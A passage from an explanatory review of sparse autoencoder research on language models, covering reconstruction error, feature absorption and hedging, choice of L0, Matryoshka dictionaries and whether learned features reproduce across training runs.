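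Wider dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. To test whether the nonlinear error contains features that a dictionary hadn't learned, Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error did modestly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about 5 points lower for interpretability. Both kinds of error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

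Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so the encoder is not the main cause of the error. They suggested trying penalties other than sparsity.

The part of the activations that the dictionary misses can include signals that control what the model does. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) tests this on translation by Gemma 3 4B. It uses sentences that the model translated well into English but badly into another language or from another source language. The difference between the average activations for the good and bad translations gave a single vector. Adding this vector at the last token of the prompt, around layer 16, switched most of the outputs to English, but no set of sparse latents reproduced the effect.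 An experiment that edits only latents cannot change what is in the reconstruction error, so a negative result may be due to the dictionary rather than the model.

A few latents in later layers clearly distinguished between related target languages. Intervening on them at the last token did not change which language the model wrote, so a latent can be readable at a token position without controlling the output there.

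### Latents that are active on most tokens

Sparse dictionaries are badly suited to information that is relevant to nearly every token, such as the token's position in the text. Suppose the activation varies above and below its average along a direction u on every token. Since latent strengths can't be negative, the dictionary needs one latent pointing along u and another along −u. Each is active on about half of all tokens, and the pair takes up one of the k places on every token in a TopK autoencoder. Researchers call such frequently active latents dense.

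If the dictionary leaves this direction out, the error is the activation's component along u, which is exactly a linear function of the activation. Dense information could therefore account for some of the linear error, as could rare features that have no latents. Engels and colleagues suggested giving the autoencoder a few extra directions with no sparsity constraint, to represent information that is hard to learn with a sparse dictionary.

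Dense latents can also distort measures of interpretability. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 2,048 latents and k = 512 on GPT-2 Small, so the average latent was active on a quarter of all tokens. Its latents were easy to describe with simple token patterns, but only because a rule that covers almost everything is often right. Dictionaries with this many active latents were worse at detecting known concepts, and removing one latent had more diffuse effects on the output.

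Gemma Scope 2 penalizes dense latents, which makes its dictionaries tidier but pushes the information those latents would have held into several sparser latents or into the error. If the signal for English is present on most tokens, this might be part of the reason Qian and Scherrer, who used Gemma Scope 2 for this model, could not reproduce the switch to English with latents.

### The circle of weekdays

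Even a perfectly reconstructed concept can be hard to recognise in a dictionary if it isn't a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. With the days numbered from 0 to 6, day a lies near

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

in a two-dimensional plane within the activation space. Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78).

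Any two-dimensional shape is a sum of two one-dimensional parts, so Engels and colleagues needed a stricter definition of a two-dimensional concept. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that are never active together. The weekday circle fits neither case, because knowing that the first coordinate is 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the second, and both coordinates are active for most days. Real activations never fit the definition exactly, so the researchers measured how closely each candidate fit it.

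A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the circle of days, but its individual latents don't show the circular structure. Four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, would be enough to reconstruct it, but most days would then need two latents at once. The sparsity penalty instead favours a separate latent pointing at each day. Someone reading the dictionary finds "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on as unrelated entries, with nothing in their labels about the order of the days.

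For a concept that varies continuously around a circle, there is no natural number of latents to stop at. If only one latent may be active at a time, the squared error is largest midway between two latents:

| Latents around the circle | Angle to the nearest latent, at worst | Squared error there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.50 |
| 7 | 26° | 0.19 |
| 12 | 15° | 0.07 |
| 36 | 5° | 0.01 |

Each added latent reduces the error a little more, so a growing dictionary may use new latents to represent ever finer pieces of a common shape instead of rare concepts.

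Latents that cover the same shape have similar decoder directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2 they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. Among 1,000 groups ranked by irreducibility, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th. The team found few other shapes they could interpret, and didn't know whether such shapes are rare or their method was too weak to find them.

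### Capturing, tiling and diluting a shape

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study the general version of this problem. A manifold is, loosely, a smooth curve or surface. They plotted activations from Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as temperature, age and colour, and found curved shapes on which similar values lie close together.

The paper distinguishes two good ways for a dictionary to represent a shape. It can capture the shape with a small, fixed group of latents that are all active everywhere on it, with strengths that vary smoothly, or it can tile the shape, giving each latent its own region. In tests of autoencoders with 512 latents on artificial data made of known shapes, capture worked best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, the shape was split across unrelated groups of latents. With many more, redundant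 latents covered the shape without dividing it clearly between them, which the paper calls dilution.

In language models, Bhalla and colleagues mostly found a muddled mix of capture and tiling. This would make individual latents misleading even when the reconstruction is good, because a label for one latent describes only a fragment of the shape, and steering with that latent can push the activation off the shape. The researchers propose looking for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, as latents that tile a shape do. Similar decoder directions alone were not always enough to find such groups.

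### What the model does with the circle

The weekday circle might be a by-product of the statistics of text, so Engels and colleagues tested whether models use it. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They concluded that the circle is "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

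That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers "what is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August six steps around the circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. The addition happens around layer 18, with the help of 28 neurons that the model also uses for ordinary sums. A circle for the answer appears only several layers later.

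The two results are compatible. The 2024 experiment moved the day in the question, which shows that the model reads its input from the circle, but not that it calculates by moving around the circle. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

Later work also casts some doubt on whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them tiny. Clock times moved a day by at most 6°, while neighbouring days were at least 44° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than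 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large change in a direction off the circle shifted it by between one and two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Earlier researchers, who had intervened close to the output, had seen smooth changes, and Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response there. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near one day's direction and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than to a point between the two days.

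This result is encouraging for sparse autoencoders, because a dictionary with one latent per day can represent seven separate directions whose strength falls as the model becomes less certain. The dictionary loses the order of the days, but researchers can recover it from the angles between the decoder directions. Weekdays are an easy case, however, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, also split into separate directions.

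## Late 2024 to 2026: why one feature does not always mean one concept

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. For example, a dictionary may have a latent for each day of the week but none for weekdays in general. Splitting is often harmless, because people can still name the narrower latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Whether two latents are better than one depends on what the researcher wants to know.

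Splitting does more damage when the language model uses the broad concept itself. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a dictionary with latents for full stops, commas and question marks but none for punctuation. The punctuation direction is still there, as a component of all three decoder directions, but a researcher who looks for a punctuation latent won't find one. Splitting also uses up latents. According to earlier work that Bussmann and colleagues cite, when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. (A broad latent that disappears at one size sometimes returns at a larger one.)

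A more serious problem, which Chanin and colleagues named absorption, arises when a latent splits only partly. The broad latent still seems to cover its concept, but it fails to activate on certain examples because a more specific latent activates on them instead.

### The first-letter test

To find out what a latent misses, researchers need a concept whose correct label they know for every token. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and asked it for the first letter of a new word, such as "dog". The model does this well, so its activations must represent the letter somewhere.

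For each of the 26 letters, the team trained a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that learns from labelled activations. They compared it with the latent whose encoder row pointed most nearly the same way, using the residual-stream dictionaries in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 collection for Gemma 2. These have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct cases on which it activates):

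F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

None of the dictionaries performed as well as the probes. Latents were precise but missed many words when L0 was low, and detected more words but were often wrong when it was high.

Some gap was expected, since the probes learn from labels and the autoencoders don't. The pattern of misses was more surprising. One latent in layer 3 has an F1 score of 0.81 for words that start with S, and anyone reading its top examples would label it that way. Yet it does not activate on the word "short", which instead activates a separate latent for "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens.

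The team checked whether this second latent also supplies the information about the letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the residual stream. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than removing any other latent did. This effect was no longer significant when the team first removed the S component from the latent's decoder direction, which showed that the "short" latent had absorbed "starts with S".

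### Why training rewards absorption

This has the same cause as the merging of concepts that always occur together. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" starts with S, so its activation is s + t. In this example, other words that start with S have the activation s.

| Word | Activation | One latent per concept | After absorption |
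|---|---|---|---|
| Other S words | s | S latent at 1; L1 total 1 | S latent at 1; L1 total 1 |
| "short" | s + t | S latent at 1, "short" latent at 1; L1 total 2 | Merged latent at 1.41; L1 total 1.41 |

The merged latent points halfway between s and t. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. With λ = 0.2, the merged latent lowers the loss on "short" from 0.40 to 0.28. The S latent does not activate on "short" if its encoder row is s − t, which gives 1 on s and 1 − 1 = 0 on s + t.

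Training can also get there gradually. If the "short" latent absorbs a fraction δ of the S direction, the L1 total on "short" is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls throughout, from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 halfway and 1.41 when absorption is complete. Gradient descent will therefore leave the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the decoder directions can have any length, so the total falls from 2 to 1.

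Replacing the L1 penalty doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, because absorption also reduces the number of active latents from two to one. In a TopK autoencoder, another latent can use the freed place, which lowers the reconstruction error. The team saw clear absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on artificial data with 12 features.

Absorption can also be partial. In another experiment on artificial data, a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, whose strength varied a little. When both were present, the general latent had a strength of 0.22 if the general feature's strength was 1.00, and was off if the feature's strength was 0.75. Absorption can also happen when the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one. When it did so 5% of the time, the general latent still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both features.

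### How common absorption is

To measure absorption across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues counted the words that met all of these conditions:

- The probe identifies the first letter correctly.
- Every latent that normally tracks that letter is silent.
- One other latent affects the model's answer much more than the rest do.
- That latent's decoder direction contains at least a small component of the probe's direction.

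The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words the probe gets right. The team found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 and their own for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and varied a lot between letters. It showed no obvious trend across layers, although the test works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. After that layer, attention has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the word's activation has little effect.

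The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction.

Absorption is hard to notice because latents are usually labelled from the texts that activate them, which don't include the cases they miss. This matters little for a latent that detects first letters, but one labelled "deception" might fail to activate on a particular kind of deception, and someone relying on it for monitoring would have no warning.

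It may also make edits unreliable. The team tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on one for another letter. This often worked in layers 7 to 9, but the averages combined words on which the edit succeeded completely with words on which it did nothing. Edits worked better with the 16,000-latent dictionaries than with the 65,000-latent ones.

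### Hedging: too few latents

A smaller dictionary has fewer specific latents to cause absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes another problem with it. When a concept has no latent of its own, training mixes part of that concept into the latents for other concepts.

Their smallest example has one latent and two features at right angles, each with strength 1. The general feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both features occur on 10%, and the specific feature never occurs alone. Ideally the latent would represent the general feature and ignore the specific one. Without a sparsity penalty, the squared errors are:

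| Direction of the latent | Error on the general feature alone | Error on both features | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the general feature | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Tilted 17° towards the specific feature | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

The tilted direction has the lowest average squared error. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones, so a small error in the common case lowers the average if it reduces a large error in the rarer one. A sparsity penalty doesn't correct this, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as an untilted one.

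Hedging can also occur between features that aren't in a hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, the latent can mix them when the sparsity penalty is weak, but a strong penalty can prevent this. If they tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a *negative* component of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't help. In these experiments, adding a second latent was enough for the autoencoder to recover both features.

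| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by | The pressure to use few latents | The reconstruction error |
| Latents available | Both concepts have one | One concept has none |
| Gets worse as the dictionary gets | Wider | Narrower |
| Concepts affected | One implies the other, at least usually | Any that are correlated, positively or negatively |

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones represent, the extra training should remove those parts from the old latents. They measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift that random directions would show. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the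 widest they tested.

In one case, a single added latent came to respond to style sheets linked from web pages. The existing latent that changed most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. The "rel" latent had apparently carried some of the style-sheet concept before the new one was added.

No dictionary width avoids both hedging and absorption. Widening the dictionary makes absorption worse. Some hedging is likely at any practical size, since even Anthropic's dictionary with 34 million latents missed many concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet had learned.

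### Choosing the wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some values of L0, the number of active latents, are incorrect. Researchers usually treat the choice as a matter of preference, because fewer active latents are easier to read and more give a better reconstruction.

One experiment used artificial data generated from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18 it still learned many of them correctly, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features.

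This happens for much the same reason as hedging. With only 5 latents available for 11 active features, each latent can reduce the error by including parts of features that tend to accompany its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the trained autoencoder with one they had built from the true features, also limited to an L0 of 5. The trained one had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct one. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it whatever the starting point.

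This undermines a standard way of comparing autoencoders. Papers on new designs usually plot reconstruction error against sparsity and prefer the design with the lower curve. At a low L0, a perfect dictionary would score worse on this comparison than one whose latents are all mixed.

The mixing also includes negative components. Texts about French poetry rarely mention Harry Potter, so a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter direction. Steering with that latent would also push the model away from Harry Potter, which may produce activations unlike any the model encounters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this partly explains disappointing steering results.

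Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so researchers looked for an indirect sign. Latents that mix concepts share components, so their decoder directions should be more similar. In artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also detected known concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

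That figure of 200 is somewhat uncertain because the curve for Gemma 2 2B had a long, shallow minimum, which rules out very low values better than it identifies the right one. In the first-letter test, individual latents scored best at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values. But that test isn't equivalent to the later one, which let a classifier combine several latents.

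A dictionary may have no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma 2 2B seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a separate threshold for each latent, handled a high L0 better than BatchTopK autoencoders did. If researchers have to guess, starting high seems safer. In the artificial data, autoencoders that began with too many active latents recovered once L0 was lowered to 11, but those that began with too few never fully recovered.

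### The price of monosemantic latents

In May 2026, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, put these failures into one framework. It describes a dictionary by three numbers. The rate R is the average number of active latents, or L0. The distortion D is the mean squared reconstruction error. The polysemanticity P measures how far the latents are from standing for one concept each:

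P = average over latents of (1 − c²)

where c is the cosine similarity between a latent's direction and the true concept direction closest to it, ignoring sign. A latent that points exactly along one concept scores 0. One that lies halfway between two concepts at right angles scores 0.5, and an equal mixture of three scores 0.67.

In the "short" example, the decoder direction of the S latent scores 0 and that of the merged latent scores 0.5, so P is 0.25. The S latent misses "short", which can be seen from its encoder row, s − t, but not from its decoder direction. The encoder row scores 0.5, and the paper's joint measure adds the encoder and decoder scores.

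Their most general theorem is that a stricter limit on P can never reduce the lowest rate achievable at a given distortion, or the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate. The proof needs no assumptions about the data, because it relies only on the fact that an extra restriction can't improve the best available option. For the same reason, it doesn't show that a stricter limit ever raises either minimum.

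To calculate the price, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are at right angles and are either absent or present at strength 1. For a monosemantic dictionary, they then prove that

D + R = average number of active concepts

Each active concept either gets its own latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or is left out, which adds 1 to the squared error. But a latent that represents two concepts at once adds only 1 to the rate for the pair.

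Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, and two latents. A and B occur together on 20% of inputs, A alone on 2%, B alone on 5% and C alone on 30%, so an average of 0.77 concepts are active per input.

| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for B, one for C | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| One latent for A and B together, one for C | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

The polysemantic dictionary uses fewer latents and also has a lower error. Here, merging A and B gives a lower error than a dictionary of B and C whenever B occurs with A more often than without it. If A and B occurred together on 5% of inputs and B alone on 20%, the errors would swap and the monosemantic dictionary would have the lower one. The result therefore depends on the data, and Mencattini and colleagues conclude that changing the autoencoder alone can't remove polysemanticity without raising the rate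 or the distortion.

Mencattini and colleagues also argue that what matters is how often concepts occur together, whereas the work on hedging had suggested that correlation matters. Two common concepts can often occur together by chance, even if they are uncorrelated. The disagreement may come from the offsets, which Mencattini and colleagues set to zero. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent on two independent features, the latent represented only one of them, and the decoder's offset learned the average contribution of the other. An autoencoder with an offset can account for chance overlap in this way, so that only correlation distorts the latents.

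The other assumptions are also strong. Assuming that concepts are at right angles rules out superposition, which was the reason for using sparse autoencoders. Each latent is also assumed to be a plain sum of whole concepts, so the slight tilts seen in hedging can't occur. The three-concept example also needs a merged latent that stays off when only A or only B is present. A ReLU latent without an offset can't do this, because if its input is positive for the sum of two directions, it must be positive for at least one of them.

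The exact formulas are therefore best read as describing an idealised case, but the trend seems to hold more generally. Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on 20 concepts represented in six dimensions, where the directions have to overlap, and added a penalty for mixed latents. Lower polysemanticity again came with a higher rate or a higher error. Nobody can calculate P for a language model because the true concept directions are unknown, so researchers have to use substitute scores of uncertain quality.

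### Matryoshka autoencoders

If clean latents have a price, one option is to pay it. Bussmann and colleagues do so with Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first few form a small dictionary that must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. A larger dictionary contains that one, a still larger one contains both, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors of all of them:

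loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + auxiliary loss

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the sum runs over the chosen sizes, and the auxiliary loss is the one OpenAI introduced to revive dead latents.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the S latent but not the one for "short". Its squared error on "short" is 2 if the S latent is inactive, because it then reconstructs nothing, and 1 if the S latent is active. With λ = 0.2, this difference is larger than any reduction in the penalty that absorption could bring. Including the S direction in the "short" latent then has no benefit, because the S latent already supplies it.

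Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a hierarchy of features. A standard autoencoder showed absorption, while the Matryoshka version kept general latents active alongside specific ones and recovered directions close to the true ones. They also found absorption in standard dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

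On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active per token, Matryoshka dictionaries had significantly lower absorption rates than standard ones. Their decoder directions were also less similar to each other, which suggests fewer composite latents, such as a single latent for "red triangle" instead of separate ones for "red" and "triangle". They were better at detecting known concepts and at removing a chosen concept without harming others. As dictionaries grew, these results usually held steady or improved, while those of other designs often got worse. However, Matryoshka dictionaries had somewhat higher reconstruction error and took modestly longer to train.

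Another drawback is that the innermost dictionary is very small, and small dictionaries produce hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso argue that Matryoshka training therefore exchanges absorption for hedging. Absorption subtracts the specific concept from a general latent's encoder row, while hedging adds it. They proposed weighting each inner dictionary's error so that the two distortions roughly cancel.

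With one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. When the three specific features were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the cases where the general feature appeared, no single weight suited all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest specific feature and slight hedging of the most common one.

Experiments on Gemma 2 2B used five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 latents, each weighted at 0.75 times the next larger one. This did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka training on several tests, including detecting concepts with few latents. Higher weights worked better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, but the researchers couldn't explain why. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in every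 training run.

### What remains mixed

A latent can activate on text with a clear shared meaning and still have no single effect on what the model does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how each removal changed the model's scores for all possible next tokens. They tested ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. In all three, few latents changed the scores in a consistent direction.

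The results depended on the kind of task. Some latents seemed to help the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt or apply a rule given there. Their effects were scattered, which makes sense because the right output depends on the word or rule. Latents linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, though usually along several directions. A latent that always helps with copying arguably does represent one thing, even though it does not strengthen or weaken one particular concept.

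A single concept can also involve thousands of latents. An automatic search for the latents that control a city's country, but not its other attributes, selected 12,900 in the ReLU dictionary and 3,654 in the Matryoshka one.

Other mixtures may be unavoidable because of where a concept's activations lie. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's activations from all others. Suppose "cold", "warm" and "hot" lie in that order along a line. One latent can pick out "hot", but "warm" takes two, one to exclude "cold" and one to exclude "hot". No set of latents can pick out "extreme temperatures" by all being active together, because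 latents that are active for both "cold" and "hot" are also active for "warm".

Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting can reduce polysemanticity but can't always remove it, especially when the task is to separate a specific concept from the rest of a broader one. They also point out that whether a latent counts as polysemantic depends on human vocabulary. A latent that responds to both tigers and cars looks polysemantic to us, but it might track a single property that the model uses and people have no word for.

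## 2025 to 2026: whether the same features appear in every training run

Every autoencoder starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called a seed. In 2025, two studies found that changing the seed often changes which latents an autoencoder learns from the same activations, and that dictionaries of different sizes also disagree. If a dictionary lists the units that a language model really uses, runs with different seeds should find the same latents in a different order.

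### Comparing two runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the outputs of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed.

To compare the dictionaries, they paired each latent in one with a latent in the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose that two latents in run A have these similarities to two latents in run B:

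| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives an average similarity of 0.7, against 0.6 for the other option, so the algorithm uses the first pairing. Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it was paired with the same latent both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

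Only 42% of the latents were shared. Later papers usually quote 30%, which comes from dictionaries with 131,072 latents for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B. A similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of 46°, but it is far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.15.

Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were rarely active and many were hard to label, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in a second run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

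Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as they added latents or let more of them be active per token, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Dictionaries trained on GPT-2's residual stream overlapped even less than those trained on MLP blocks. Tiny dictionaries overlap much more. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used 15 latents to sort a reasoning model's sentences into types, and on average 93% of the latents matched between pairs of runs.

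Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that much better agreement is possible. They report a score of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries trained on language-model activations. This score is the average similarity of matched pairs, so it can't be compared directly with the share of latents above a similarity threshold. For example, if 60% of pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but at most 60% of the latents would be shared.

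They also adapt a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose that two dictionaries both reconstruct the data perfectly with k active latents, and that in neither dictionary do two different codes of this kind give the same activation. The dictionaries must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if the data cover enough combinations. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

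k × (number of ways to choose k latents from m)²

examples. That is about 940,000 for 16 latents with three active. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. Real dictionaries also have substantial reconstruction error, so the theorem shows that sparsity can make a dictionary unique, but not that it does so for a language model.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

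Even if every run gave the same result, researchers would still have to choose a dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives the right units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test whether a dictionary was complete, researchers added latents to it one at a time from a larger dictionary, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the researchers have to replace the matching latents with the new one.

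Leask and colleagues worked with the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one usually lowered the error if its similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 met this criterion when compared with the 768-latent dictionary. One of them responds to "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's average error is 2.70 on inputs where this latent is inactive and 3.29 where it is active, while the larger dictionary's error rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. By adding new latents and swapping overlapping ones, the researchers could turn the 768-latent dictionary step by step into one with 12,288, and the error fell on average along the way.

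Some latents in the larger dictionaries were similar to several latents in the smaller one and seemed to combine them. The sparsity penalty can cause this. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, uses two of them for a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its latents are less basic.

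### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. It learned 2,304 "meta-latents" and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent's label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an autoencoder of similar size that the team had trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

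This is good evidence that the latents in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that they consist entirely of shared components, because the meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained part of the Einstein direction might be specific to Einstein.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, and that researchers should try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist.

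### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

A latent could fail to reappear because it was noise, or because the second run described the same information with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to tell these apart by training 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one run, they calculated

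reappearance rate = (other runs with a latent of similarity at least 0.7) / 95

About half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their labels were more often about spelling, such as 'the substring "wr" at the start of words'. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents.

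The decoder directions of unstable latents, however, occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and roughly the same dimensions in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs often find the same region of activation space but end up with different axes within it.

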